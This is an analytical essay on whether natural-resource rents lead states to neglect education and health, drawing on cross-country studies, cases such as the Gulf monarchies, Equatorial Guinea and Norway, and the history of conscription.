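Countries with more natural capital did worse on every measure of education in the study. Where natural capital's share of national wealth was 18 percentage points higher, government spending on education was lower by about 1 percent of national income. Where the share was only five points higher, expected schooling was one year shorter for girls and almost the same amount shorter for boys, and secondary enrollment was about nine points lower. In 1997, members of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, sent 57 percent of their young people to secondary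 school, compared with 64 percent worldwide.

Poverty explains much of this pattern. When Gylfason adjusted for countries' income in 1965, the gap in secondary enrollment shrank by about half. His measure also counts farmland, so a poor country of small farmers scores high even though it lives almost entirely from labor. Schooling also lowers the score, because it adds to human capital and so reduces nature's share of the total. Gylfason acknowledges this bias but thinks it is small, since other measures, such as raw materials' share of exports, give similar results for economic growth. But those measures are also shares, so they rise when a country's other industries do badly.

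Stijns (2001), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at mineral wealth and the rent it brings. Among 102 countries between 1970 and 1999, those with more mineral wealth accumulated more human capital. An extra dollar of rent led to about five cents of extra education spending a year. The result held when he compared countries at similar levels of development, and he found no sign that the cause was educated countries discovering more minerals. The result fits the economist Albert Hirschman's conjecture that mines do little business with the rest of the economy but bring governments a lot of revenue.

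Five cents of each dollar of mineral rent is slightly more than the 4 to 4.5 percent of GDP that governments worldwide spend on education, so by that measure they treated the rents much like any other national income. But much of the rent goes to governments, which spend about 14 cents of every dollar on education, and five cents is low by comparison.

### Shares that fall while spending rises

Most studies measure education or health spending as a share of GDP. Oil adds to GDP, so the share can fall even when schools receive more money. Suppose a country with 5 million children starts producing oil worth 100 billion a year, and the government collects 60 billion of this and gives schools an extra 3 billion. Spending per child rises by 600 a year, but if education spending was more than 3 percent of GDP before the oil, its share falls.

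| | Before oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Government budget | 25 billion | 85 billion |
| Education spending | 5 billion | 8 billion |
| Education spending per child | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Education as a share of GDP | 5% | 4% |
| Education as a share of the budget | 20% | 9% |

Spending per child rises by 60 percent, while education's share of GDP falls by a fifth and its share of the budget falls by half. If the government instead spent five cents of each oil dollar on schools, as in Stijns's estimate, education spending would double to 10 billion. Its share of GDP would stay at 5 percent, but its share of the budget would still fall, to about 12 percent. In this second case, a researcher could conclude that oil had raised education spending, left it unchanged or cut it, depending on whether they measured it per child, as a share of GDP or as a share of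 the budget.

Spending per child is the best guide to what children receive, although oil booms tend to raise wages, so 60 percent more money may not buy 60 percent more teaching. Education's share of the budget is a better guide to the government's priorities, since a ruler who no longer gains tax revenue from educated workers may spend more on each child just because he is richer, while using most of the new money for something else.

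Measuring oil wealth as a share of GDP has a similar problem, because the share also depends on the size of other industries. Suppose two countries each earn $10 billion from oil, but other industries produce $90 billion in one and $30 billion in the other. Oil makes up 10 percent of GDP in the first and 25 percent in the second. The second country looks more dependent on oil because its other industries are weak, and bad schools may have helped to make them weak.

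### How governments divide the money

Cockx and Francken, in *Extending the concept of the resource curse*, studied public health spending between 1995 and 2009. They compared each country with itself over time, using five-year averages and adjusting for income, foreign aid and the share of people over 65. When natural capital's share of national wealth was ten percentage points higher, public health spending was lower by 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP. That is about 3 to 5 percent of the world average, which was 3.7 percent of GDP.

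The study found a similar result using natural capital per person, which does not rise just because other industries are weak. It estimates that doubling natural capital per person would reduce health spending by about 0.3 percent of GDP. But health spending is still measured as a share of GDP, so a rise in oil prices could lower that share even if spending itself did not fall. Adjusting for income should remove part of that effect, but perhaps not all.

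Cockx and Francken's *Is there a Natural Resource Curse on Education Spending?* found that education spending was also a smaller share of GDP in countries that depended more on natural resources. It covered 140 countries over the same years and made similar adjustments. The effect came mainly from "point-source" resources, such as oil and minerals, which companies extract at a few sites. This fits the idea of a rentier state better than Gylfason's results do, because farmland needs many workers and rarely pays for a government by itself.

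Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, criticized measuring spending as a share of GDP and looked instead at how 139 governments divided their budgets between 1992 and 2010. On average, education received 13 percent of the budget. High resource rents were associated with a lower share for education, mainly in autocracies. The table shows what his estimates imply after adjusting for income, debt, aid, the number of children and other differences.

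| Autocracy score (0 = most democratic, 6 = most autocratic) | Change in education's share of the budget when rents are higher by 10 percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 points |
| 2.1 (average) | −1.6 points |
| 4 | −3.4 points |

When Endrikat compared each country with its own past, the estimates still pointed the same way, but the pattern was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. He also used the death rates of colonial settlers to predict which former colonies would be autocratic, on the theory that Europeans built better institutions where they could safely settle. The pattern looked stronger in that test, but the test covered only about 40 countries.

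Endrikat suggests that autocrats may spend less on education because educated people are more likely to demand democracy. Autocrats with oil money still face that risk, but they collect much less of the tax revenue that might have made it worth taking.

Income support carries less of that danger, and autocracies with high rents seemed to spend a larger share of their budgets on social protection. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when Endrikat adjusted for income, age and other factors, and he found only weak signs of it in comparisons over time. He found no evidence that these governments spent a larger share of their budgets on the armed forces.

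When a country's rents rose by 10 percent of GDP, health's share of the budget fell by a little over one percentage point, a noticeable drop given that the average share was 8 percent. Health spending did not necessarily fall, because the budget usually grows when rents rise.

### More schooling after oil discoveries

The economist Brock Smith avoided some of these problems in *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) by studying countries that had almost no oil in 1950 and later found a lot. He compared 16 such countries, plus Botswana, which found diamonds, with countries in the same region that remained poor in resources. Most of the discoveries depended on geology, new drilling technology and world demand, so they should have had little to do with how well a country ran its schools.

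Outside the rich countries of the OECD, production raised average schooling by about 0.9 years. Before production began, schooling had not been rising faster in the new producers than in the comparison countries, and the producers' lead later reached about 1.2 years. The estimate is based on nine countries. Smith could build a separate comparison for eight countries, and schooling rose in five, changed little in two and fell behind in one.

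Schooling grew even though the rest of the economy seems to have suffered. In the ten countries with suitable data, output per person outside oil and gas was about 17 percent lower than Smith estimates it would have been without the discoveries. So the extra schooling was probably not a response to growing industries that needed skilled workers.

Votes cannot explain much of it either, at least in Africa and the Middle East. Eight of the new producers there were not democracies in 1970, and none of the eight had become one by 2008, compared with half of the 32 undemocratic countries in Smith's comparison group.

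These findings are some of the best evidence that states can expand schooling when their revenue no longer depends mainly on workers. But oil also made some families richer, and they may have kept their children in school longer without any change in policy. Smith had to leave out countries that already produced a lot of oil in 1950, such as Saudi Arabia, which have relied on oil revenue the longest. He also measured years of schooling, which don't show whether pupils learned more.

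### Conflicting results on child deaths

Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, found that among 167 countries, those with little petroleum reduced deaths among children under five more than petroleum-rich ones did. He argues that governments have more reason to improve children's health when they can't rely on oil revenue. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality*, which covers 136 countries from 1951 to 2010, found higher infant mortality and lower life expectancy after giant oil discoveries.

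Smith found the opposite for infants. In new producers outside the OECD, infant mortality was about 11 deaths per 1,000 births lower after production began. This result is less convincing than his schooling result, because deaths had already started to fall faster before the oil flowed. In separate comparisons, infant mortality fell in six countries, rose in three and changed little in two.

The studies may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wigley's includes countries that have had oil for generations, while Smith's covers only new producers and their neighbors. Smith also measures from when production takes off, often years after the discovery. A study that starts with the discovery includes years before the government has earned anything from the oil.

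Wigley's finding is consistent with falling child deaths in oil states, because a country can improve steadily and still do worse than others. Oil can also harm health in ways unrelated to public spending. Raveh and Zhang, who study people living near Chinese oil fields, point out that a field can improve health through development and damage it through pollution.

Oil states look especially bad when compared with other countries at similar incomes. *From mines and wells to well-built minds* (de la Brière and Filmer 2017) reports that children in resource-rich African countries are more likely to die before their first birthday, and less likely to attend school, than children in other countries with similar national income. But a country that has just struck oil can become a middle-income country within a few years, while others at that level may have spent decades building clinics and training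 nurses. The new oil producer would lag behind them for a while even if its government spent the money well.

De la Brière and Filmer also found that these governments spent less on education and health than other African governments did, and got less for what they spent. A slow start would not easily explain why they spent less than poorer neighbors.

How long a ruler expects to stay in power also seems to matter. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) found that among undemocratic countries, oil was more likely to harm children's survival where leaders had short time horizons. Such leaders have more reason to spend oil money on the supporters they need now than on clinics that would help everyone later.

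Falling oil prices can interrupt gains in health even when a government's priorities stay the same. *Short-term effects of national-level natural resource rents on life expectancy* looked at Angola, Gabon, Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of Congo, where resource rents averaged more than a fifth of GDP. In all but Equatorial Guinea, life expectancy rose fairly steadily when resource prices were high, but rose more slowly or fell in the 1990s, when prices were low. HIV was also spreading in that decade, though fewer than 5 percent of people in these countries had it.

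### Oil money in Brazilian towns

Comparing places within one country avoids many of the differences between nations. Brazilian municipalities receive royalties from Petrobras, the national oil company, whether or not their residents are productive. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, used differences in oil output to study what municipal governments did with this income.

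Municipalities with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending more on public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure, payments to residents and household income increased much less than the reported spending would suggest, if at all. In a 2009 version of the study, Caselli and Michaels also found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors.

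The missing money suggests theft or waste more than a decision to neglect people whose work was not needed. A mayor who openly decided that schools were no longer worth the cost would have no reason to report spending more on them. The two causes may be connected, though, since a government that depends less on local taxpayers has less reason to fear their complaints. The Brazilian results also show that studies measuring only spending can mislead, because budgets can grow while services barely improve.

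### Families who see less reason for school

People can get fewer years of schooling even when the state provides just as many schools. In *We Don't Need No Education*, Gradstein and Ishak used surveys of more than 580,000 adults in 15 African countries. They compared provinces with and without oil to see how the oil price during people's childhood affected their later education. In all 15 countries, oil provinces keep a significant part of the oil revenue.

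High prices in the first five years of life led to more schooling, but high prices between the ages of 10 and 14 led to less, especially for girls. Their estimates imply that doubling the average price at those later ages cost a child about two to four months of school. (The study itself reports a far larger effect, but it treats a change in the logarithm of the price as if it were a percentage.)

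Gradstein and Ishak think that oil money helps families pay for schooling but also makes future wages seem less important to them, because they expect other income. Money that arrives early in childhood does more good, since children who learn basic skills find later lessons easier. Girls who were 10 to 14 when oil prices were high married earlier and had more children.

A lack of schools does not seem to explain the result. Gradstein and Ishak used another survey that asked whether the neighborhood had a school, and found that oil prices affected the answers no differently in oil provinces than elsewhere. The answers don't show whether the teachers were good, but they suggest that some families would send their children to school for less time even if the state kept every school open.

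Demand for labor can also draw children out of school. Gradstein and Ishak cite a study of African gold mining which found that children got less schooling if gold prices were high during their adolescence. The proposed explanation is that they could find work in the mines. As in the case of the landowners who opposed schools, people's labor can be in demand without anyone having much reason to educate them.

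### How much missing demand for labor explains

Cockx and Francken estimated that unaccountable government and unstable growth together explained about 12 percent of the link between natural resources and health spending. Not all of the other 88 percent can be attributed to the state's reduced need for labor, because it also includes the effects of anything they didn't measure, any errors in measuring institutions, and probably some of the distortion from using shares of GDP.

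Some direct evidence supports a labor effect in education. Cockx and Francken found that natural resources reduced education spending partly by crowding out industries that employ skilled workers. Birdsall and Sabot explain how this can happen in *Natural Resources, Human Capital, and Growth* (2000). Resource exports raise the value of the currency, which makes it harder for farms and factories to sell abroad, a problem economists call Dutch disease. This leaves fewer good jobs for poor people, so they gain less from education. Employers then have less reason to support schools and pupils have less reason to study, so a fall in schooling does not show whose incentives changed.

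Endrikat's results suggest that political institutions matter more than the lack of labor demand alone. He estimates that education's share of the budget hardly falls in democracies with high rents. It should fall there too if oil made governments neglect schools simply because they needed fewer productive workers. A reasonable interpretation is that oil removes one reason to educate people, and that the effect depends on how many others the government has. The evidence is not strong enough to assign each cause a percentage, especially since the difference between autocracies and democracies was much weaker in comparisons over time.

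Together, Stijns's and Smith's findings make it unlikely that oil usually leads governments to provide less schooling than they would have without it. More likely, total provision grows, but by less than the new income would allow, and autocracies put more of the money into other things.

A state that permanently stopped needing labor might cut health and education spending more than oil states have. Oil runs out, and a government that expects this has a reason to educate the people whose work will have to support the country afterward. If machines could do the work indefinitely, the government would not have that reason.

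## Oil-funded states: the record of particular countries

Oil-funded states differ widely in what they provide. Kuwait keeps its residents about as healthy as Norway does, but its pupils learn far less than Norway's. Oil once gave Equatorial Guinea an income per head similar to that of some European countries, while more than four in ten of its primary-age children were out of school.

### Nine countries on one scale

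The World Bank's *Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+)* (2026) estimates how much human capital a child born today can expect to build up by age 65 if conditions stay as they are. Each point is worth about 1 percent of future earnings, at least for gaps of up to 20 or 30 points. The index adds up three scores:

- Health combines adults' chances of surviving from 15 to 60 with the share of young children whose growth is not stunted.
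- Education combines years of schooling, test results and university completion.
- Work depends on how many people have jobs, and how many of those are paid employees.

The table shows scores for 2025. The "gap" is the difference between a country's total and the total predicted from its GDP per person. The last column gives science scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, as listed by Singapore's Ministry of Education in *Mean scores of participating education systems in PISA 2025*. The OECD average was 482.

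| Country | Total (max. 325) | Gap | Health (max. 50) | Education (max. 188) | Work (max. 87) | PISA science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 266 | +7 | 48 | 158 | 61 | 470 |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 263 | +15 | 48 | 147 | 67 | 458 |
| Bahrain | 234 | −7 | 47 | 128 | 58 | – |
| Qatar | 229 | −38 | 48 | 108 | 73 | 434 |
| Saudi Arabia | 210 | −34 | 45 | 124 | 40 | 413 |
| Oman | 206 | −16 | 46 | 109 | 51 | – |
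| Kuwait | 195 | −37 | 48 | 95 | 51 | – |
| Botswana | 157 | −36 | 40 | 86 | 31 | – |
| Algeria | 155 | −32 | 46 | 95 | 15 | – |

A dash means the country did not take part in PISA 2025. Norway's PISA score is less certain than the others because its sample of pupils did not meet all the test's standards.

Seven of the nine countries have less human capital than their income predicts. A sudden rise in income can cause part of such a gap, as in Africa's new oil producers. Guyana, where oil production began in 2019, has the largest shortfall in the index, at 90 points. Some countries without much oil also fall well short, including Panama (48 points) and Luxembourg (33).

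Oil states look better next to their neighbors. Saudi Arabia's total is 210, compared with 170 for Jordan and 161 for Egypt, which both have far less oil.

### Long lives and weak schools in the Gulf

The six Gulf monarchies are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Oil still supplies around nine tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue and more than half of Saudi Arabia's.

Health improved greatly after the oil money arrived. Life expectancy in Saudi Arabia was in the mid-40s in 1960 and is now in the late 70s. In Bahrain, deaths before age five fell from 23 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 8.8 in 2024, according to UN IGME's *Child Mortality Report 2025* (2026). The health scores of Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE equal Norway's, though the adult part of these scores is probably inflated because many residents are migrants who had to pass a medical examination to enter and who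 often go home if they become seriously ill.

Schooling also started from very little. *Foreign language learning policy in the United Arab Emirates*, by Al Hussein and Gitsaki, describes how children once memorized the Quran and learned basic reading and arithmetic in *kuttabs*. Oil money later paid for school systems, universities, hospitals and welfare services. The anthropologist Madawi Al-Rasheed writes that kings and sheikhs took all the credit for these, which suggests that they valued the political support it could bring.

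Pupils have learned much less than these countries' incomes would suggest. Saudi Arabia's science score is 69 points below the OECD average, and Qatar's is 48 points below. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that 15-year-olds gain about 20 points in a year of school. Saudi pupils may therefore be roughly three years behind, although the OECD warns against applying this rule mechanically to differences between countries. Uzbekistan, which is far poorer, scored about the same as Qatar and 25 points more than Saudi Arabia.

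Kuwait did not take part in PISA, but its education score in the World Bank's index is also low, at 95 points. Each year of schooling at the standard of the best-performing systems counts for 12 points, so Kuwait's score equals at most eight such years, and fewer once the points for university degrees are subtracted.

The UAE does better, but its average score is a poor measure of the schools that the state runs for its citizens. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan praises performance of Dubai schools in global evaluation* (2026) reports that Dubai's private schools, which teach many foreign children, ranked among the world's top ten. The UAE as a whole still scored below the OECD average, so other schools must have scored much lower.

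Science scores rose in both Qatar and the UAE between 2015 and 2025 (OECD, 2026), but reading scores in the UAE have hardly changed. According to Ridge and Farah's *The 30%* (2012), the country scored 431 in reading in the 2009 round, when the OECD average was 493. In 2025 it scored 433 and the average was 461. The gap halved mainly because the OECD average fell.

Lack of money does not explain the uneven results of education in some of the wealthier Arab states. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) reports that officials there are frustrated by these results even though their governments spend a fifth of their budgets on education. Governments worldwide spend about 14 percent. A World Bank report praised the region's governments for building schools and recruiting teachers, but found that they had given too little attention to incentives and public accountability (Education Week, 2008).

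### Public jobs that required no diploma

Pupils also lacked an incentive to study. Around 2010, close to 90 percent of working citizens in Qatar and the UAE had government jobs. Ridge and Farah report that the UAE's police and army had until recently hired young men who had not finished secondary school. Emirati men with doctorates did not necessarily earn more than much less educated men in the police, the army or local government.

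Many young men in the UAE left education early. Men made up less than 30 percent of students at the country's public universities and colleges, which are free for citizens. In 2005, only about half of the male school leavers who won places at two of these institutions took them up, and those who didn't often said they had found a job.

Ridge and Farah surveyed 347 men at one group of public colleges. Seventy percent had at least one friend who had dropped out of school, and 30 percent did not know what job they wanted at age 30. The survey covered only men who had continued their education, so it cannot show why others left. Schools for boys were also poor, and men have fallen behind women at universities in many countries that do not guarantee public jobs. Emirati women studied for longer than men even though they were more likely to be unemployed, so job prospects were clearly not the only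 influence on how long people studied.

The way a state shares its oil money can affect how much pupils gain from studying. Suppose the police pay 20,000 a month to any citizen who joins, and a private firm pays 15,000 to those who finish school. A boy who can join the police would earn no more by graduating. If the state instead paid every citizen 10,000 whether or not he worked, graduating could raise his income from 10,000 to 25,000. Gulf pupils' low scores may therefore be partly a side effect of how their rulers support citizens, and not a sign that rulers wanted them to know little.

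### Why the UAE's rulers reformed their schools

The UAE's rulers could fund their government without taxing educated workers, yet they spent heavily on making schools more demanding. The political scientist Calvert Jones spent 15 months among them to find out why. Her research led to an article, *Seeing Like an Autocrat* (2015), and a book, *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017).

Massimo reports in *For the Emirates, an à la carte Enlightenment?* that the Emirati education reforms replaced much of the memorization and religious teaching with English, science and civics, often taught by Westerners. The government also introduced standardized tests and brought a New York University campus to Abu Dhabi.

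Jones listened to the jokes and stories that members of the elite told in private, and regularly interviewed one of the ruling monarchs. Many of the elite had studied in the West when young and came home with simplified ideas of how modern, productive people behave. They found young Emiratis listless and entitled by comparison. They also expected the oil to run out, which would leave these young people to support the country. Jones concludes that memory and emotion, as well as the wish to stay in power, influenced the rulers.

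The conversations were private, but they were with an American researcher, and the UAE's rulers had good reason to look enlightened to the West. Massimo thinks presenting the country as stable and friendly was undeniably part of the purpose. *A Precarious Balancing Act* (2025), a study of universities in Qatar and the UAE, links their rapid expansion both to plans for a "knowledge economy" and to the rulers' political legitimacy.

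A ruler who did not expect the oil to run out might still want an educated population out of pride, or to impress foreigners. Such a ruler could be more willing to fund a famous university than good teaching in every village, since visitors are more likely to notice the university.

According to Al-Rasheed's review of the book, Jones found that young people became more patriotic and more interested in voluntary work, without demanding democracy. But they felt more entitled, and seemed no more willing to work hard or take risks. Al-Rasheed objects that Jones overlooked around a hundred educated Emiratis whom the state had detained since 2011 for demanding political rights. The UAE has used surveillance and prison to control the political risk of educating its people.

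Pupils at the UAE's technology high schools seem to have been more motivated than pupils at the ordinary government schools Jones compared them with. The National's *Study shows which UAE schools have most motivated students* quotes one technology school pupil who said he worked harder because teachers kept reminding pupils that the country needed them in science and engineering. But ambitious pupils may also have been more likely to choose a technology school.

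Other Gulf states have similar plans for life after oil. Saudi Arabia launched Vision 2030 in 2016 to develop other industries and move citizens into private jobs. Since then, the share of Saudi women who work or are looking for work has risen from about a fifth to about a third. Learning has improved less. Between 2018 and 2022, the average mathematics score rose 16 points to 389, while the reading score fell 17 points to 383, according to The National (2023). In 2025, the mathematics score was 390 and the reading score was 387. Science scores did improve between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD.

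### Neglect in Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, had ruled for twelve years when companies found oil there in 1991. Income per head was then about $330 a year and peaked at $24,304 in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2009) found that living standards had not improved substantially even though GDP had grown more than fiftyfold.

Obiang repeatedly promised to put health and education first. Human Rights Watch's 2017 report *Manna From Heaven* shows how the government divided its budget in 2011, the latest year for which figures were available at the time.

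| Use | Share of the 2011 budget |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 82% |
| Education | 3% |
| Health | less than 2% |

Forty-five other countries with similar incomes spent at least four times as much on health and education. In 2012, 42 percent of primary-age children were not in school, and half of those who started primary school never finished. More than half the population had no safe drinking water nearby, the same share as in 1995.

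The infrastructure included useful roads and ports, but also a new capital in the jungle, which the International Monetary Fund expected to take half of all public investment in 2016. Human Rights Watch found that companies belonging to the president, his relatives and senior officials won large public contracts. Some businesspeople said officials had encouraged them to inflate their bids and pay kickbacks. Construction contracts let rulers profit in ways that spending on teachers' salaries does not.

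Most of the government's spending on services went to a few people. It built two modern hospitals that charged more than most citizens could afford. At the main public hospital in the capital, patients had to pay before treatment, and staff regularly turned away those who could not. The government's plan for its Education for All program allotted 64 percent of the money to universities, which had 2 percent of the students. This was nearly 90 times as much per university student as per student at other levels.

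The government did not reliably provide even cheap protection against infection. The reported share of infants vaccinated against tuberculosis fell from 99 percent in 1997 to 35 percent in 2015. The vaccine mainly protects young children from severe disease and does little to stop adults from spreading tuberculosis, so the elite had little to gain from vaccinating other people's children. But a government that feared contagion would also have had reason to provide clean water.

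The evidence has gaps. The government kept poor records, and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such abuses, interviewed only 35 people on its visit. The World Bank's index also omits Equatorial Guinea because the country's data are more than ten years old. Some things did improve. The UN estimates that maternal deaths fell by two thirds between 1995 and 2015. The country was already very poor and badly governed before the oil, so resource rents did not start the neglect, but they let Obiang stay rich and in power without ending it.

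### Norway, Botswana and Algeria

Norway had compulsory schooling, elections open to all adults and a national insurance system before it found oil in 1969. Voters could therefore defend these services and decide how to use the new money. The state saves most of its oil revenue in a fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. It still taxes work heavily to pay for most of its budget, so it gains revenue when people earn more. Norway shows that oil need not weaken public provision, but it cannot show what a state would do if it no longer needed workers.

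Norwegians had an average income of $112,710 in 2023 and could expect to live 83.3 years, according to the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025). Norwegian pupils, however, scored 470 in science, below the OECD average and only 12 points above pupils in the UAE. But Norway's schools differ very little from one another, with less than 10 percent of the variation in science scores occurring between schools, compared with 31 percent in the average OECD country. The OECD found unusually large differences between pupils in the UAE.

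Botswana and Algeria fall between Norway's success and Equatorial Guinea's neglect. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966 and gets much of its public revenue from diamonds. Algeria has been mostly authoritarian and depends on oil and gas. The two countries score almost the same on the World Bank's index, and both score more than 30 points lower than expected for their incomes.

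Botswana and Algeria have similar totals, but Botswana compares better with its neighbors. Its total of 157 is higher than those of Namibia (141), Zimbabwe (139) and South Africa (132), and its education score is also higher than theirs. Algeria's 155 is between Tunisia's 161 and Morocco's 147, although neither neighbor has nearly as much oil and gas. Botswana's government seems to have turned its resource rents into human capital more successfully than Algeria's, but two countries are too few to show that elections explain the difference.

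Algeria has done better at keeping people alive. Its health score of 46 equals that of the United States, and deaths before age five fell from 51.6 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 21.6 in 2024. In Botswana the rate rose from 51.5 in 1990 to 79.8 in 2000, as HIV spread. In 2002 the government began offering free HIV treatment, with help from foreign donors. UN IGME puts the 2024 rate at 33.3, but the true figure could be anywhere from 9.6 to 111, so it is unclear which country now has the lower rate.

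### The Gulf's migrant workers

Gulf governments do more for citizens than for migrant workers, even though their economies depend more on the migrants' labor. In the UAE, foreigners make up about 90 percent of the population, and the economy could not run without them. Most employed citizens work for the government, in jobs that often exist to give them an income.

Citizens nevertheless receive far more. The UAE's federal universities are free for Emiratis and admit almost no one else. In Dubai, 99.6 percent of their students were citizens, according to figures that Ridge and Farah cite. Most foreign children attend fee-charging private schools, and low-paid workers usually cannot bring their children at all. A migrant's right to stay generally depends on having a job, so migrants have no public pension to retire on.

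Gulf states can need migrants' labor without paying to improve it, because workers' home countries, such as India and Nepal, have already paid for their schooling, and employers can replace workers they lose. Gulf governments also do not tax wages, so when a migrant becomes more productive, the benefit goes mainly to his employer, who may soon lose him.

Migrants get some health protection, mostly of kinds that suit employers or protect other residents. Since 2025, the UAE has required private employers throughout the country to buy health insurance for their workers. Gulf governments also screen migrants for infections such as HIV and tuberculosis. They can deport people who test positive or refuse them entry, so they have less reason to treat them.

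Citizenship therefore predicts what people receive in the Gulf much better than the value of their work does. The bidoun are stateless people who do not receive the same benefits as citizens, even though many come from families that have lived in the region for generations. Al-Rasheed mentions that they, like migrants, are missing from the UAE's campaign to shape its citizens.

Rulers may provide for citizens out of a sense of duty to their own people, or because citizens can threaten them more than foreigners can. Citizens belong to families and tribes whose support a monarch wants, while he can deport foreigners who protest. Comparing how Gulf states treat citizens and foreigners cannot distinguish between these motives. Citizenship also does not guarantee benefits where the ruler decides who has it. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024.

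The small number of citizens also makes generosity affordable. If a state earns 40 billion a year from oil and good services cost 5,000 per person, covering one million citizens takes an eighth of that income, while covering 40 million people would take five times as much as the state earns. Covering migrants too would quickly make the Gulf's generosity more expensive. But a small population is not enough to make a state generous, since Equatorial Guinea was not, with only about a million people to provide for.

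The Gulf monarchies are also unusual because they have relied on the United States, and before that on Britain, to defend them against stronger neighbors. This protection has reduced their need for mass armies, and so for healthy, literate recruits, though the UAE introduced conscription for men in 2014. It has also given them a reason to care how Western governments see them. A state without powerful allies might spend more on soldiers, or worry less about its reputation.

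Gulf rulers may educate children because they expect the oil to run out, but that does not explain why they pay for retired citizens' pensions and medical care.

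## What states do for people they do not need

Oil-funded states may need their citizens' work again one day. Rich countries also spend heavily on people whose work they will probably never need, including the retired and people with severe disabilities. These countries kept paying for young men's schooling and health care after ending the draft, and they supported mining towns after the mines closed.

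### Young men after the mass army

Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers had to live mainly off the farmland around the battlefield. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) argue that armies grew when trains could carry their food and ammunition, and shrank when precision weapons could hit distant targets without large numbers of troops nearby.

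They tested this on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The working-paper version (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives averages for the years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The two world wars account for most of the increase in the last row. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, wartime forces were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in the military was about two percentage points higher. That share fell by two points after 1970, around the time effective cruise missiles appeared. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable rise after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army.

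Each additional 1,000 kilometers of railway was associated with about 44,000 more troops. This figure might be misleading, because governments that wanted big armies may have built more railways. But states that took over their railways, often because of military threats, tended to build less new track afterward than states that left them in private hands.

The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and Onorato and colleagues get similar results with nuclear weapons instead of cruise missiles, so they can't tell which technology mattered. Politics also played a part, since the United States ended its draft in 1973 amid anger about the Vietnam War and who had to fight in it.

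Health and education spending did not fall after governments stopped drafting people, though it should have if they had been paying mainly to get good soldiers. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, when public health spending was about 3 percent of national income. By 2019 that share was more than 7 percent. In the United States, public health spending rose from under 3 percent of GDP in 1973, when the draft ended, to about 8 percent in 2019.

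Education spending did not collapse either. In Britain it rose from under 4 percent of national income around 1960 to nearly 6 percent in the mid-1970s, then fell to just over 4 percent by 2019. In the United States it was roughly 5 percent of GDP in both 1973 and 2019. Children made up a smaller part of the population by then, so the same share of GDP paid for more schooling per child.

These figures can't show that ending the draft had no effect. Health spending rose partly because populations aged and treatments became more expensive, and it might have risen faster if armies had still needed millions of healthy men. The world wars' effect on social spending also faded over the same decades. But by the time the draft ended, both countries had enough other reasons to keep paying, including their employers' need for skilled workers.

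### The new conscription laws

Several European governments have recently begun to draft or examine more of their young people. Croatia's parliament restored compulsory military service in October 2025 after a 17-year break, as OSW's *Short conscription period, big ambitions* (2025) reports. The first 800 recruits began training in March 2026, and the government plans to call up 4,000 people a year, according to The Star's *Croatia to re-launch mandatory military service after 17 years* (2026).

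Denmark now drafts women as well as men and has extended standard service from four months to eleven. It plans to increase its intake from 5,000 conscripts a year to 7,500 by 2033. Defense News' *Denmark begins extended military conscription in response to Russia, Trump* (2026) adds that most Danish conscripts have long been volunteers.

Germany's military still relies on volunteers, but since January 2026 the law has required men to complete a questionnaire when they turn 18. It covers health, fitness and educational qualifications, according to *New military service is coming*. From July 2027, men born in 2008 or later must also have a medical examination. If too few people volunteer, parliament can pass another law to make service compulsory, as the German Federal Government's *New attractive military service plan passed* explains.

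The examinations will cover about 300,000 men a year. DW reports that the defense ministry must replace the local conscription offices that Germany abolished when it ended compulsory service in 2011. The army had already summoned hundreds of men by September 2026, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026). Germany had about 186,700 soldiers at the end of July, according to Militarnyi's *The Bundeswehr Grows Despite Record Numbers of Service Refusals* (2026). Germany wants more than 260,000 by 2035, plus 200,000 reservists.

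These plans are much smaller than the drafts of the world wars. Croatia's would take roughly one young person in ten, and Denmark's about one in eight. *Von Totalförsvar bis Freiwilligendienst* (Weber, 2026) compares several countries and finds that most rely on volunteers while keeping the option of compulsory service. The European Union's defense commissioner wants Europe to be able to deploy around 100,000 troops quickly, but *Europe's military buildup runs into a recruitment crunch* (Euronews, 2026) reports that experts expect them to be hard to find.

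The United States planned to start registering men for a possible draft automatically in December 2026. The main aim was to save money, and the Washington Examiner's *US to automatically register eligible men for military draft starting in December* (2026) described an actual draft as unlikely in the near future.

Germany will again have a yearly count of unfit young men, like the counts that alarmed European governments before the First World War. It's too early to know whether this will lead to more spending on children's health. American experience suggests that an army can respond in cheaper ways. A Defense Department study in 2020 found that 77 percent of Americans aged 17 to 24 would need a waiver to enlist, because of their weight, drug use, health or other problems. In 2022 the army started a course that gives applicants up to 90 days to lose weight or improve their test scores. By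 2024, about a quarter of the army's new recruits had taken the course.

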